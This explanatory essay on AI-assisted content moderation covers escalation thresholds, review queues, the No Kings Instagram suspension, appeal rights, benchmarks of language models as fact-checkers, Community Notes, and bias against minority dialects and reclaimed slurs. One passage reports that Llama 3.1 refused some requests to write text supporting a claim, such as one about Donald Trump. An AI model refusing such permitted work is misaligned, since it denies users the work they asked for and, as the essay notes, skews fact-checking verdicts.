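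Many designers want to show moderators more than that. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, describes systems in which the model gives moderators its reasons on hard cases and highlights the relevant policy clauses. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024) tested explanations on 25 Snapchat moderators and found that structured ones made them faster. Speed matters when 8,000 cases a day go unread, but moderators can also get faster by thinking less. Even without the model's reasons, a moderator who sees the ban on intimidation highlighted beside a post can guess what the model decided, so the platform should also show any clause that favours leaving the post up.

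### Whether the post stays visible

While a post waits, it is either up or down, and either may be wrong. The cost of escalation therefore has to include the wait. Let *R* be the decision risk, the expected cost of the best automatic action, and let *v* be the share of the post's useful life that passes before a person decides. If the platform takes that best automatic action in the meantime, waiting has an expected cost of *vR*. Escalation then costs *r* + *vR*, where *r* is the cost of the review itself, and it is worthwhile only if

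*v* < 1 − *r*/*R*.

Under the speech-first costs used earlier, passing the counting-centre post at 60% has an expected cost of 0.6, holding it costs 2, and review costs 0.5. The post should stay up while it waits, and escalation is worthwhile only if a person decides within the first sixth of the post's useful life. If the author posts at 6 pm on Tuesday for a gathering at 6 pm on Thursday, the reviewer has to decide by 2 am on Wednesday. This assumes that the harm builds up evenly over the 48 hours. Many posts reach most of their readers early, which makes the deadline earlier.

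An AI reviewer should decide whether to hide a post while it waits for human review using the same threshold it would use without human help. Under the safety-first weighting, it should hide the post if the chance that it breaks the policy is more than one in six. That makes sense for a suspected home address, but for a political post, a long wait does most of the damage of a hold before a human has decided anything. If a platform hides an innocent post for three days and then approves it, the platform may record one correct decision even though it wrongly kept the post from readers for those three days.

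### When the queue is full

Suppose the staff can decide 2,000 cases a day and normally receive 1,900. On election day, 3,900 arrive, and 1,900 remain unread at midnight. If arrivals then return to normal, the team can clear only 100 of the backlog a day, which takes 19 days. If staff take cases in order of arrival, a post escalated the morning after the election waits almost a full day and many later ones wait for hours, but most of this delay would not show in a monthly average.

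Fixed thresholds make a backlog worse because they send the same kinds of post to the queue however long it is. Lykouris and Weng propose a rule that takes congestion into account. For each kind of post, it multiplies the expected loss per hour without review by the number of hours the post will stay in view, then compares the weighted result with the number of similar posts already waiting. With a weight of 1, an expected loss of 0.5 an hour over 24 hours gives a result of 12, so the post joins the queue if fewer than 12 similar posts are waiting. Otherwise the model's decision stands. When a moderator becomes free, they review a post from the kind with the most waiting, after adjusting for how quickly people can judge each kind.

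They measure losses against a benchmark that has the same limited staff. If posts can stay in view for up to *ℓ* periods, the average loss can grow in proportion to *ℓ* when decisions rely only on the model or only on people. With their rule, the loss grows at most with the square root of *ℓ*, and they prove that no deterministic rule can do fundamentally better. For example, if posts stay in view 100 times as long, the loss can grow a hundredfold under either of the simpler approaches, but only about tenfold under their rule.

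The proof assumes that human reviewers always recognise a post's true harm. The rule also makes human review scarcest when public debate is busiest. During a protest, thousands of similar posts may arrive together, and the longer their queue gets, the more of them the model decides alone. Platforms can bring in more staff before a scheduled event such as an election.

Platforms choose how many moderators to employ. Tonneau and colleagues simulated moderation with the numbers of moderators that Twitter reported, and found that it prevented only 24.5% of users' exposure to hate speech, averaged over six languages. They estimate that preventing 80% of the exposure in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. With more moderators, a person would have reviewed more of the posts, but some disputes would have remained because human raters agree only moderately on what counts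 as hate speech.

### The No Kings suspension

Instagram took down the No Kings account at about 1:30 pm Eastern time on Saturday 17 October 2026, while the coalition was holding nearly 3,000 events. The page came back after about 90 minutes, but Business Standard's *Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension, says Meta* (2026) reports that organisers did not regain full access until 5:33 pm, about four hours after the suspension.

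Just after 6 pm, Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said that accounts can trigger automated systems by posting, sharing or commenting very frequently, and that No Kings had done so. He called the action an error and apologised. The coalition replied that it had "posted only a handful of times and livestreamed to thousands" in the 24 hours before the suspension (Legum, 2026, *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest*).

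On Sunday, Stone gave a different explanation. He wrote that Meta's security systems had detected a tool based on Anthropic's Claude reading profiles, posts and hashtags at roughly four times the normal rate, in bursts that looked like bot traffic. He added that about an hour after the suspension, an automated review had found that the account should not have been taken down. He didn't say which tool it was, who was running it or what it was doing for the account. According to Common Dreams' *'The Public Deserves Answers'* (2026), the coalition then gave Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, 24 hours to explain.

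According to Meta, the error came from a security system misreading an account's behaviour, rather than an AI reviewer misjudging a post. The case is still good evidence about delay. Meta found its system's mistake within an hour, which is fast for most review queues, but that was too late because the events took place that afternoon. Wallace reports that Meta promised human review within two hours for campaign advertising accounts in Brazil, which would also have been too slow here.

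When a correction can't arrive in time, the check has to happen before the suspension. Meta could require a person to approve any suspension of a large account during an event the account is publicly organising. It could also choose a narrower remedy. If the problem was rapid reading, as Stone said in the second explanation, slowing the reading would presumably have solved it and left the coalition's posts online.

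### How escalation can widen gaps between groups

Sending doubtful cases to people usually makes the remaining automatic decisions more accurate on average. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) shows that this can also widen the accuracy gap between groups. It happens when a model's confidence is low on its mistakes about one group but high on its mistakes about another.

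Suppose 1,000 of the same 10,000 daily cases are in a minority dialect the reviewer often misreads. The numbers are invented.

| | Majority dialect | Minority dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong before escalation | 800 (8.9%) | 200 (20%) |
| Escalated | 1,700 | 300 |
| Wrong verdicts among those escalated | 660 | 40 |
| Wrong among the remaining automatic decisions | 140 of 7,300 (1.9%) | 160 of 700 (22.9%) |

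Escalation lowers the overall error rate of the automatic decisions from 10% to under 4%, but raises it for minority-dialect speakers. Before escalation, the reviewer misjudged their posts a little over twice as often as other people's, and now it does so twelve times as often. They also wait more, since 30% of their posts join the queue, compared with 19% of other people's. The same paper found that abstaining can still work well when a model is already equally accurate for every group, so a platform should check for gaps in accuracy between groups before it switches escalation on.

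Newer evidence suggests that the wait for review is also unequal across languages. In the Tamil–English test described earlier, mixed-language texts went to review about twice as often as English ones. In a simulation, Tonneau and colleagues found that around 1,000 moderators could prevent most exposure to hate speech in German, while Arabic would need at least ten times as many for a similar result. With the staffing Twitter reported, Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese remained "effectively unmoderated". The simulation concerned missed violations, but on a platform that hides posts until someone reads them, the same shortage would keep innocent Arabic posts hidden for longer.

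### What notice and appeal must contain

An author can't correct a hold without knowing about it. In the European Union, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires online services to give affected users a clear and specific statement of reasons. The duty covers removals, reduced reach, lost payments and suspended accounts, with an exception for deceptive commercial content in bulk. The statement has to give:

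- the restriction and, where relevant, its duration and the countries it covers;
- the facts behind it, including whether the platform acted on a report;
- any use of automation in finding the post or making the decision;
- the law or the platform rule at issue, and why the post breaks it;
- the ways to challenge the decision.

The article makes no exception for posts waiting for review. A platform that hides a post during that wait is restricting its visibility, so it arguably owes the author a notice immediately.

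Article 20 requires all but the smallest online platforms to run a free electronic complaints system, open for at least six months after each decision. People who reported a post can use it too, if the platform left the post up. The platform must handle complaints in a timely, diligent and non-arbitrary way, and reverse a bad decision without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise the outcome, and the platform may not decide complaints by automated means alone, so having a second model review the first model's decision isn't enough.

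"Timely" sets no deadline, and having six months to complain doesn't help someone whose post is about a gathering on Thursday. The Santa Clara Principles, which EFF and other organisations wrote and then revised in 2021, are more specific. They call for review by people who took no part in the first decision and who know the language and cultural context, and for a chance to submit further information. They also suggest faster appeals for time-sensitive posts, such as political content during an election. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, EFF, 2026) argues that accountability has to keep pace with automation, and faster appeals during elections are one way to do that.

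A good notice also helps the reviewer. If the author of the counting-centre post learns that the doubt concerns the last sentence, they may be able to settle the case in a minute by replying with a link to the party's appeal for observers. A message that the post "violates community standards" doesn't tell the author what to address. The No Kings account shows why a notice should include the facts as well as the rule. The organisers could dispute Meta's first explanation because they knew how often they had posted, and Meta had replaced that explanation a day later.

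### Why reversal rates are not error rates

Users who lose an appeal in the EU can go to an independent dispute body. According to the European Commission, these bodies overturned the platform's decision in about half of the Facebook, Instagram and TikTok cases they closed in the first half of 2025. Meta says about one in ten of its removals are mistakes. Both figures could be correct, because the people who appeal are not a random sample of the people whose posts came down.

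Suppose a platform holds back 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly, so its error rate is 10%. Of the 100 people whose posts were wrongly held, 30 appeal, as do 45 of the other 900. If the appeals staff judge every case correctly, they reverse 30 of 75 decisions, or 40%. If spammers then start to appeal automatically, so that 570 of the 900 appeal instead of 45, the staff still reverse the same 30 decisions, but the reversal rate falls to 5% even though the error rate hasn't changed.

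A low rate can therefore mean that first decisions were careful, that many appeals had no chance, that people whose posts were wrongly held back have given up appealing, or that the appeals staff defer to the original decision. If the same model decides both times, it will tend to repeat its mistakes, which keeps the rate low. The rate hardly reflects false passes, since most people who see a bad post never report it, let alone appeal.

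Appeals can still reveal a repeated fault that a small random sample would miss. But to estimate how often the AI reviewer is wrong, the platform has to randomly sample both the posts the reviewer held and the posts it passed, and have people judge them without seeing the original verdict. These judgements count toward the same 2,000 that people make each day.

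## Claims whose truth is disputed

Someone who rechecks the counting-centre post can read the conversation around it, but won't learn from it whether anyone stole the last election. Many posts depend on disputed factual claims like this one. The reviewer often has to act before it can find out whether the claim is true, and sometimes before anybody knows.

### A procedure for factual claims

The reviewer can work through such a post in five steps.

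1. Write down the exact claim. "They stole the last one" could mean that officials falsified the count, that a party bought votes, or that a court wrongly kept a candidate off the ballot. Evidence about the count answers only the first of these.
2. Decide whether the author asserts the claim. The same words can appear in a joke, a question, an opinion or a quotation, and a journalist who quotes a false claim to rebut it hasn't asserted it. Some people do spread rumours by "just asking", so a question mark doesn't settle the matter.
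3. Check whether the policy forbids false claims on this subject. If it doesn't, the claim's falsehood is no reason to hold the post, though another rule may be.
4. Assess the evidence, including its date and whether the sources are independent of one another.
5. Ask what harm follows if the claim is false and the post stays up, and what people lose if it is true and the post comes down.

Working in this order stops the reviewer from confusing confidence about the facts with confidence that the post breaks the rule. The policy in this example forbids false claims about how officials count votes. Suppose the reviewer is 95% sure that officials counted the last election honestly, but thinks there is only a 50% chance that "stole" refers to the count. The probability that the post breaks this rule is 0.95 × 0.5, or about 48%. A reviewer that considered only whether the election was stolen would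 have reported 95%.

Language models have trouble with the second step. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built a system that wrote corrections for Community Notes, which lets users of X attach notes to misleading posts. Raters who found fault with the notes marked 37% of the AI's notes as unnecessary, compared with 26% of the notes people had written on the same posts. The model had often mistaken jokes, satire or personal opinions for claims that needed correcting. A reviewer that made the same mistake would take the post down, which is worse than adding an unnecessary note.

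The fourth step can have several outcomes besides "true" and "false".

| State of the claim | Example | What the reviewer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | "Drinking bleach cures COVID-19" | Apply the policy |
| Unsettled | "The fire at the depot was arson", while investigators are still at work | Pass, with context if there is any, unless the possible harm is grave |
| Newly changed | "Our polling station has moved to the school" | Look for sources dated after the supposed change |
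| Value judgement phrased as fact | "The new tax is theft" | Treat it as an opinion |

A claim is settled when people able to check it independently have reached the same answer and no serious investigation is still open. An official statement may be good evidence, but it doesn't settle a claim by itself. The polling-station claim is the most urgent of the four, because publishing it if it is false will send voters to the wrong place, while holding it if it is true will keep them from learning where to go. The reviewer should send it straight to a person who can phone the election office.

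### When a model's knowledge is out of date

A language model learns from text collected up to a certain date, its training cutoff. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-5.2's cutoff as August 2025. Suppose a finance minister resigned in November 2025. The model has learned from thousands of texts that describe her as the minister and from none that mention her resignation. If it relies only on its training, it may confidently call a post reporting the resignation false.

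Tests on old claims can overstate how well an AI reviewer will judge new ones. *VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) collected 25,000 claims from 104 fact-checking organisations and found that models did worse on claims published after their training cutoffs. One reason may be that the models had already seen the fact-checkers' verdicts on older claims. A platform should therefore test its reviewer on claims published after the model's training cutoff, tell it today's date, and never let it hold back a post merely because it has no record of the event.

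Retrieval (searching current sources before answering) fixes much of the problem. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six chatbots on emerging news over 14 days. They answered 88% of the questions correctly on average, and the best reached about 95%. Gemini 3 Flash made an error about once in 22 questions and GPT-5 about once in seven. The conditions were favourable, however, because the questions were factual and concerned events already in the news.

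A search can't find evidence that doesn't exist yet. Xu and colleagues took 737 news events from November 2025 and had people judge 4,392 claims about them, using only the evidence available at each of three points in time. About two-thirds of the claims eventually proved true or false. The evidence was enough to decide only 24% of those three days before the headline, 96% on the day of the headline, and 99% three days after it. Waiting a day can therefore help a lot, at least for events that make world news. A fire in a small town may never get that much coverage, and the post under review may be the first report of it. In such cases, finding no source is a reason to abstain or pass the post, not evidence that its author is lying.

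A model can also find good sources and still get the facts wrong. In *NewsBench* (2026), four models with web search answered 3,135 prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score for source quality, but 41% of its answers contained at least one false claim. ChatGPT used lower-rated sources, but only 9% of its answers contained a false claim. Claude's answers made about 17 checkable claims each, of which 4% were false on average, so a long answer can easily include an error even when most of its claims are true. Fast-moving events are harder still. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes how Grok, X's AI assistant, struggled in the first days of that war despite its access to live posts.

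### Facebook's ban on "man-made" COVID-19 claims

Human decision-makers can also treat an open question as closed. In March 2020, Facebook was removing false claims about COVID-19 cures and the location and severity of the outbreak. It left theories about the virus's origin to outside fact-checkers, and Meta's *Combating COVID-19 Misinformation Across Our Apps* (2020) lists these theories among claims that "don't directly result in physical harm". If fact-checkers rated a post false, Facebook labelled it and showed it to fewer people.

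On 8 February 2021, after consulting the World Health Organization and others, Facebook began removing the claim that COVID-19 "is man-made or manufactured". *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed*, a running series of updates by the company's head of integrity (Rosen, 2020), records the change. Facebook called the claim "debunked" and warned that it might remove accounts that repeatedly shared such claims. On 26 May it dropped the ban, citing "ongoing investigations into the origin of COVID-19".

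In the days before, the *Wall Street Journal* had reported that three scientists at the Wuhan Institute of Virology went to hospital in late 2019 with symptoms consistent with the virus, according to GigaLaw's *Facebook to Stop Banning Posts Claiming Covid-19 Virus Man-Made*. President Joe Biden had ordered his aides to find answers about the virus's origin, and Rappler reported that US intelligence agencies were pursuing rival theories, potentially including a laboratory accident.

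The reversal did not prove the banned claim right, since three sick scientists don't show that anyone manufactured a virus. News from May also can't show that Facebook was careless in February. It is fairer to judge the company by applying its own standard to what it knew at the time. According to Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a PAO on the Removal of COVID-19 Misinformation*, it removed health misinformation in an emergency when public health authorities concluded that a claim was false and likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm.

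Facebook could cite the experts it had consulted to support its judgment that the claim was false. Its case that the claim was harmful was much weaker, because it had put origin theories among the claims that don't directly cause physical harm, and the February announcement didn't explain what had changed. Other claims it banned that day, such as that vaccines are toxic, could lead someone to refuse a vaccine, but a belief about where the virus came from has no such direct effect. If that belief encouraged attacks on people of Chinese descent, a rule against incitement would deal with that without banning discussion of the virus's origin. The removals therefore look wrong by Facebook's own standard, whatever the origin of the virus.

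The case also shows why the exact claim matters. Researchers could have collected a natural virus that then escaped from their laboratory by accident, so a virus from a laboratory need not be man-made. They could also have altered a virus and released it by mistake. The claim that somebody released it on purpose needs separate evidence. Facebook's wording covered only claims that the virus was man-made, yet AFP's *Facebook reverses ban on content suggesting Covid-19 is man-made* (2021) described a ban on posts suggesting that COVID-19 "emerged from a laboratory". If professional journalists could confuse the two claims, a reviewer working from a one-line rule probably would too, and would hold back posts about accidental leaks that the rule didn't cover.

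Given what people knew in February 2021, the five steps would have led a reviewer to pass posts about the origin of COVID-19 and add context to the false or unsupported ones. A platform that bans a factual claim should also set a date to reconsider the ban. Meta (2022) ended its COVID-19 misinformation rules globally after the emergency declaration behind them had lapsed. However, a claim can become uncertain long before an emergency ends.

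### Tests of language models as fact-checkers

An AI reviewer would apply such a ban much faster than Facebook's moderators could, so it matters how well models judge claims for themselves. Published scores vary greatly, mostly because the tests give the models different help.

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, gave 15 models 6,137 claims that the American fact-checker PolitiFact had already rated on a six-step scale from "true" to "pants on fire". GPT-4o matched PolitiFact's rating 27% of the time from memory, 77% with web search, and 92% when it also received summaries of relevant PolitiFact articles, including their verdicts. This measure is strict, since answering "false" instead of "pants on fire" counts as an error, and newer models would do better from memory. But GPT-4o did well when it could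 find somebody else's answer. With search alone, 46% of its responses linked to the PolitiFact article that had rated the claim. A reviewer can't rely on finding such an article for a claim nobody has checked.

Models are also poor at recognising when they can't decide. DeVerna and colleagues allowed the answer "not enough information". When the right article was missing from the summaries, models often gave a verdict anyway, and when they did abstain, they had often received the right article. How often a model abstains also varies greatly from test to test:

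- Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, tested five models on 61,514 claims in 30 languages. GPT-4o was the most accurate, at 73%, but declined to classify 43% of the claims. The smallest Llama 3.1 model declined only 10%, with an accuracy of 63%.
- In *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025), Llama 3.1 had no outside sources and answered "not enough evidence" for nearly half the claims.
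- Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, studied Grok's answers to X users who asked whether a post was true. Of 24,439 posts, Grok called 40% true and 38% false, gave a mixed answer on 20%, and declined to judge 2%.

These differences probably come as much from the instructions and the available sources as from how uncertain the claims were. A platform therefore has to measure how often its own reviewer answers "cannot determine", and check a sample of those cases to see whether the evidence was missing.

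Human experts aren't a perfect standard either. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, compared ratings of 100 posts and found that human fact-checkers agreed with one another 64% of the time, while Grok's verdicts on X agreed with theirs 54.5% of the time. The API versions of Grok agreed with the fact-checkers about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. Grok and its rival Perplexity gave opposite verdicts, one true and the other false, on 13.6% of the posts that both had rated.

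The political direction of a claim also makes a difference, though it is harder to establish why. Renault and colleagues found that both assistants rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning ones, as professional fact-checkers and crowds of ordinary raters had in earlier research. That could reflect a real difference in accuracy, a bias the raters share, or both. DeVerna and colleagues found that GPT models with search tended to cite left-leaning sources with high reliability ratings, which leaves the same question open.

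*Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) tested models on German political questions, some of which contained false premises. Where GPT firmly knew the facts, it rejected misinformation most often when it concerned the far-right AfD (57%), followed by the left-wing Die Linke (52%), so the results did not show a simple left–right gap. Rejecting a falsehood is correct, so these figures don't by themselves show unfairness. The damaging error would be to reject true claims about one party more often than true claims about another.

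*(Fact) Check Your Bias* also found that Llama 3.1 refused some requests to write a passage supporting a claim, for example one about Donald Trump. These requests were for writing rather than for judging a post, but some fact-checking systems have a model draft the case for and against a claim before it judges the claim. If the model will write only the case against, the verdict will lean towards "false".

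### Adding context instead of holding

A platform that can't establish whether a claim is true can leave the post up and attach other evidence. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) notes that corrections work with surprising consistency across party lines. In a survey experiment by Renault and colleagues, verdicts from language models changed beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do. But when people knew that a verdict came from Grok, their responses split along party lines.

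Community Notes tries to avoid that problem by requiring agreement between people who usually disagree. Volunteers write notes and rate one another's as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. An algorithm then explains each rating roughly as

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant).

The algorithm estimates raters' viewpoints from their past ratings, and in practice these viewpoints closely match the left-right divide. If only left-leaning raters like a note, the algorithm attributes their ratings to slant and the note's helpfulness score stays low. If both sides like it, slant can't explain the ratings, so the score rises, and X displays the note once the score passes a threshold. Suppose 80 of 100 raters lean left. A note that all 80 like and the other 20 reject has 80% support, but the algorithm would favour a note that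 70% of each side likes.

Relying on agreement spares the platform from ruling on the truth, but an accurate note that one side resents may never appear. The scheme also can't reassure readers that a questioned post is accurate, because X displays only notes that call a post misleading. Wack and Warren found that contributors had written 2,981 notes confirming posts that users had questioned, and X displayed none of them.

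Displayed notes seem to work. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) cite one study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and another that found 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. Miller and colleagues run Community Notes, so they have an interest in its success, but other researchers produced these findings.

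Notes are much weaker on speed and coverage. Wack and Warren checked 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about in January and February 2026, and found that only 3.3% had a displayed note months later. The typical note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok, which usually answered within about a minute. Saju and colleagues cite research showing that false information can get 95% of its views within 24 hours. If a post has already had 80% of its reposts when a note appears, cutting the rest by 46% prevents only about 9% of the total.

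AI has increased the supply of notes. X has let AI systems propose them since September 2025, and by September 2026 the number of notes displayed each day had risen by 86%. The largest AI writer, which Miller and colleagues operate, produced 52% of displayed notes in June 2026. When it and another writer both proposed notes on a post, its note came first 60% of the time. People still rate notes to decide which ones appear, so faster writing removes only part of the delay. The AI writers also must wait for users to signal doubt about a post, and half the posts were already more than three hours old when they entered even the broadest feed.

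Li and Bakker's field test suggests that AI notes can win broad approval. They compared 1,614 notes by their system with 1,332 by people, using 108,169 ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI's notes about 0.1 higher than the human notes, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. If most notes come from a few AI systems, a platform should watch whether that difference between groups grows.

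Adding context can mislead people too. Wack and Warren cite an experiment in which labelling some false headlines made the unlabelled ones seem more accurate. This is a worry when about 97% of questioned posts carry no note. A label that only reports the model's doubt may be worse than no label. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), people became more likely to believe false headlines when an AI fact-checker was unsure about them, and less likely to believe true headlines that it had wrongly called false. A note should therefore give readers evidence they can check, not just the reviewer's verdict.

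### Whether passing disputed claims lets falsehood spread

People who want platforms to hold disputed claims can cite these delays. If notes reach 3% of questioned posts, and reach them late, then "pass and add context" usually means passing a post without context, and some falsehoods will spread that a hold would have stopped.

Holding every post that users doubted would stop many that appear to be accurate. Of the 19,042 posts that Grok rated either true or false, it rated 51% true, so this policy would have taken down about 9,800 posts that Grok rated true. Holding only the roughly 9,300 it rated false would be far better, but some of those may not be false. When Wack and Warren checked a sample with Perplexity, its verdicts differed from about 20% of Grok's "false" ratings. At that rate, about 1,900 of the held posts would not be rated false by Perplexity.

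The objection is strongest when the facts are settled and the harm is quick and grave, as with posts that recommend drinking bleach or give a false polling date. A note that arrives seven hours later can't help someone who has already drunk the bleach. The reviewer should hold such posts if the policy allows.

An AI reviewer can recognise a claim that people have already checked much more easily than it can investigate a new one. In April 2020, according to Rosen, Facebook used about 7,500 fact-checking articles to label some 50 million posts, or more than 6,000 posts per article. This uses scarce expertise efficiently, but one wrong article could mislabel thousands of posts, and so could an article applied too broadly, to posts that make a slightly different claim. The reviewer should therefore compare the exact claims, and a correction to an article should automatically reopen every decision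 that relied on it.

For a new claim that would do serious harm if false, the platform can limit the post's reach for a few hours while evidence comes in. Like a hold placed when the reviewer is unsure, the limit should end unless someone finds grounds to keep it, because investigations can last for years.

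## Minority opinions and the speech of minority groups

A reviewer that checks claims against what most sources say can easily start treating any departure from the majority as a warning sign. Debates about moderation add to the confusion by using "minority" for three different things:

- A minority opinion is one that few people hold, such as the view that citizens chosen by lottery should replace elected politicians.
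- Minority-group speech is the dialect or idiom of a community. It often expresses opinions that nearly everyone shares, such as that the queue at the post office is too long.
- A minority judgement is the verdict of raters whom the other raters outvote. It concerns the people who assess a post, not the person who wrote it.

An AI reviewer makes errors on minority opinions because their wording is rare. Its training data contains few posts in favour of a parliament chosen by lottery, for example, so it judges such posts partly by what they resemble, and "get rid of every last politician" resembles a threat. Speech by minority groups depends on context that the reviewer often lacks, especially who is talking to whom, since a word that is a slur from a stranger can be a greeting between friends. Developers also discard minority judgements when they use a majority vote to reduce several raters'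 verdicts on a training example to one label.

### How majority votes cause both kinds of error

Suppose a policy forbids attacking people for belonging to a group, and ten raters label posts to train a reviewer. Eight are outside the community the posts are about, and two are inside it. One post contains a reclaimed slur, a word that outsiders used as an insult and members now use among themselves with pride or affection. Six outsiders call the post abusive, but neither insider does. Another post attacks the community with a coded phrase that sounds harmless to anyone who hasn't heard it before, and only the two insiders recognise it.

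| Post | Outsiders who see a violation | Insiders who see one | Majority label | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reclaimed slur | 6 of 8 | 0 of 2 | Violation | False hold |
| Coded attack | 0 of 8 | 2 of 2 | No violation | False pass |

If the insiders are right both times, the reviewer learns to silence the community and to leave it unprotected, because in each case the people who understood the post were too few to win the vote.

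Changing the threshold can't fix this. If 60% of raters object to the reclaimed slur and 20% object to the coded attack, any threshold low enough to hold back the attack also holds back the slur. Giving insiders' votes more weight can fix it, but each insider's vote must count more than twice as much as an outsider's to clear the slur, and more than four times as much to catch the attack. Giving the two groups an equal say overall would still leave the vote on the attack tied.

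A reviewer trained on majority labels can look excellent when tested on majority labels. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research in which a toxicity classifier's AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.73 once the researchers accounted for the raters whom the majority had overruled. Recording the share of raters who object can help in deciding what to escalate, but it doesn't show who objected or why.

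### Dialect and reclaimed slurs

The best-documented case is African American English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews the research, beginning with a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues. The study found that features of the dialect correlated with toxicity labels in widely used hate-speech datasets. Models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were written in African American English or by people who identified as African American. Raters were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its probable dialect, so some of the errors came from missing context that was easy to supply.

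A 2022 study by Sap and colleagues found that raters with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to object to language that attacked Black people. If a developer hired many such raters, the resulting reviewer would wrongly hold back some of Black users' speech and let through some attacks on them.

These studies tested older classifiers. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six language models and found that they preferred to continue a text in standard American English even when the text so far was in African American English, a dialect with over 30 million speakers. Grammar triggered the preference more than vocabulary did, especially double negatives such as "ain't nobody". Newer models therefore still tend to correct the dialect, but this was a test of how they write, so it doesn't show that they would hold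 posts written in it.

Reclaimed slurs are harder to judge because the text does contain the offending word. HateCheck, a set of test sentences published in 2021, includes "We fought hard for queer rights" and "That's only natural for a queer like you". Its creators tested four systems, which correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of the sentences with harmless reclaimed slurs but almost all of those with harmless swearing. Sabadin and colleagues attribute the difference to training data, which contains enough friendly swearing for a model to learn that it is harmless, but few slurs used in solidarity.

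That shortage persists. *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride* (2026) describes a contest to detect reclaimed slurs in English, Spanish and Italian tweets. The data was limited, reclaimed uses were far outnumbered by other uses, and the way speakers reclaim a slur varied with language and culture. When reclaimed uses are so rare, a model can classify most tweets correctly without ever recognising a reclaimed slur.

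### The 2025 audit of Twitch

Twitch, a live-streaming site, gives streamers AutoMod, a tool that uses machine learning to catch unwanted chat messages and show them to a moderator. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, audited it by setting up streams that only they could see. One bot posted messages, another recorded which ones appeared, and a third recorded which ones AutoMod stopped and why. The team drew over 107,000 comments from four research collections and set the filters for discrimination and slurs to maximum.

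AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful messages and flagged about 16% of the harmless ones. It did worst on the two collections of implicit hate, which relies on stereotypes and insinuation, catching only 6% and 7%. When the researchers replaced the names of groups with slurs for those groups in 110 hateful messages that AutoMod had missed, it caught all 110.

Shukla and colleagues next tested for the opposite error, flagging speech that the rules allow. Twitch's guidelines allow words that might otherwise break its rules when the speaker clearly means to be empowering or affectionate. The researchers chose 20 sensitive phrases and had GPT-4o write educational or empowering statements around them. AutoMod flagged 89.5% of the statements at a middle setting and 98.5% at the maximum. The test was small and used phrases likely to set off the filter, so 16% is a better guide to how AutoMod treats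 harmless messages in general. Together, the two experiments show that adding a slur led AutoMod to hold messages it had passed, and that a supportive purpose did little to prevent a hold.

The audit also tested whether AutoMod uses the surrounding conversation. AutoMod blocked the same 35 of 100 hateful messages whether they were sent alone or mixed with 100 harmless ones. This is weaker evidence because the harmless messages came from a research collection and weren't replies to the hateful ones, so a reviewer that did use context might have made the same decisions.

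Shukla and colleagues prompted language models with Twitch's guidelines, and these models caught more of the hate than AutoMod, which isn't a language model prompted with a written policy. Replacing older filters with such models could therefore help considerably.

### The 77% figure for Arabic

EFF reports that Meta's algorithms for detecting terrorist content "incorrectly deleted nonviolent Arabic-language content 77 percent of the time" and also failed to detect hate speech in many instances. The 77 percent figure is widely quoted and comes from internal Meta documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager.

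The 77% is more likely to be the share of deletions that were wrong than the share of nonviolent Arabic posts that were deleted, though the wording allows either. If Facebook had deleted 77% of all nonviolent Arabic posts, little Arabic would have been left on the site. A system can reach 77% wrongful deletions while judging most posts correctly. In the earlier example, where 1% of posts break the policy and the reviewer catches 90% of them, wrongly holding 3% of innocent posts would make about 77% of the held posts innocent.

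Other leaked material supports this. Arab News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021) reports that Facebook found it had erred in nearly half of the Arabic takedowns that users appealed, though appealed takedowns aren't a random sample. In May 2021, during fighting in Gaza, Instagram briefly banned the hashtag #AlAqsa because its algorithms had confused the Jerusalem mosque with a militant group. Human moderators also struggled with spoken dialects. According to KQED's *The Facebook Papers*, for most dialects the company had nobody who understood them, and it had no system for sending posts in the other dialects to the people who did.

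All of this predates Meta's switch to language models, so the 77% shouldn't be read as a current error rate. EFF says researchers in the region still report overzealous moderation. It also cites a 2025 report that found errors in labelled datasets in Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili, partly because companies hired few raters who speak those languages. A better model trained on those labels would reproduce the errors more accurately.

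### Jury learning

Gordon and colleagues proposed replacing the hidden majority with a jury that the platform chooses openly. Their system learns to predict how each rater in a collection would score a new comment. A moderator specifies the gender, race and politics of twelve jurors. The system then draws matching raters, averages their predicted scores, and repeats this with 100 juries to get a stable verdict. It models each juror on a particular person's past ratings, unlike the prompted perspectives in the panels described earlier.

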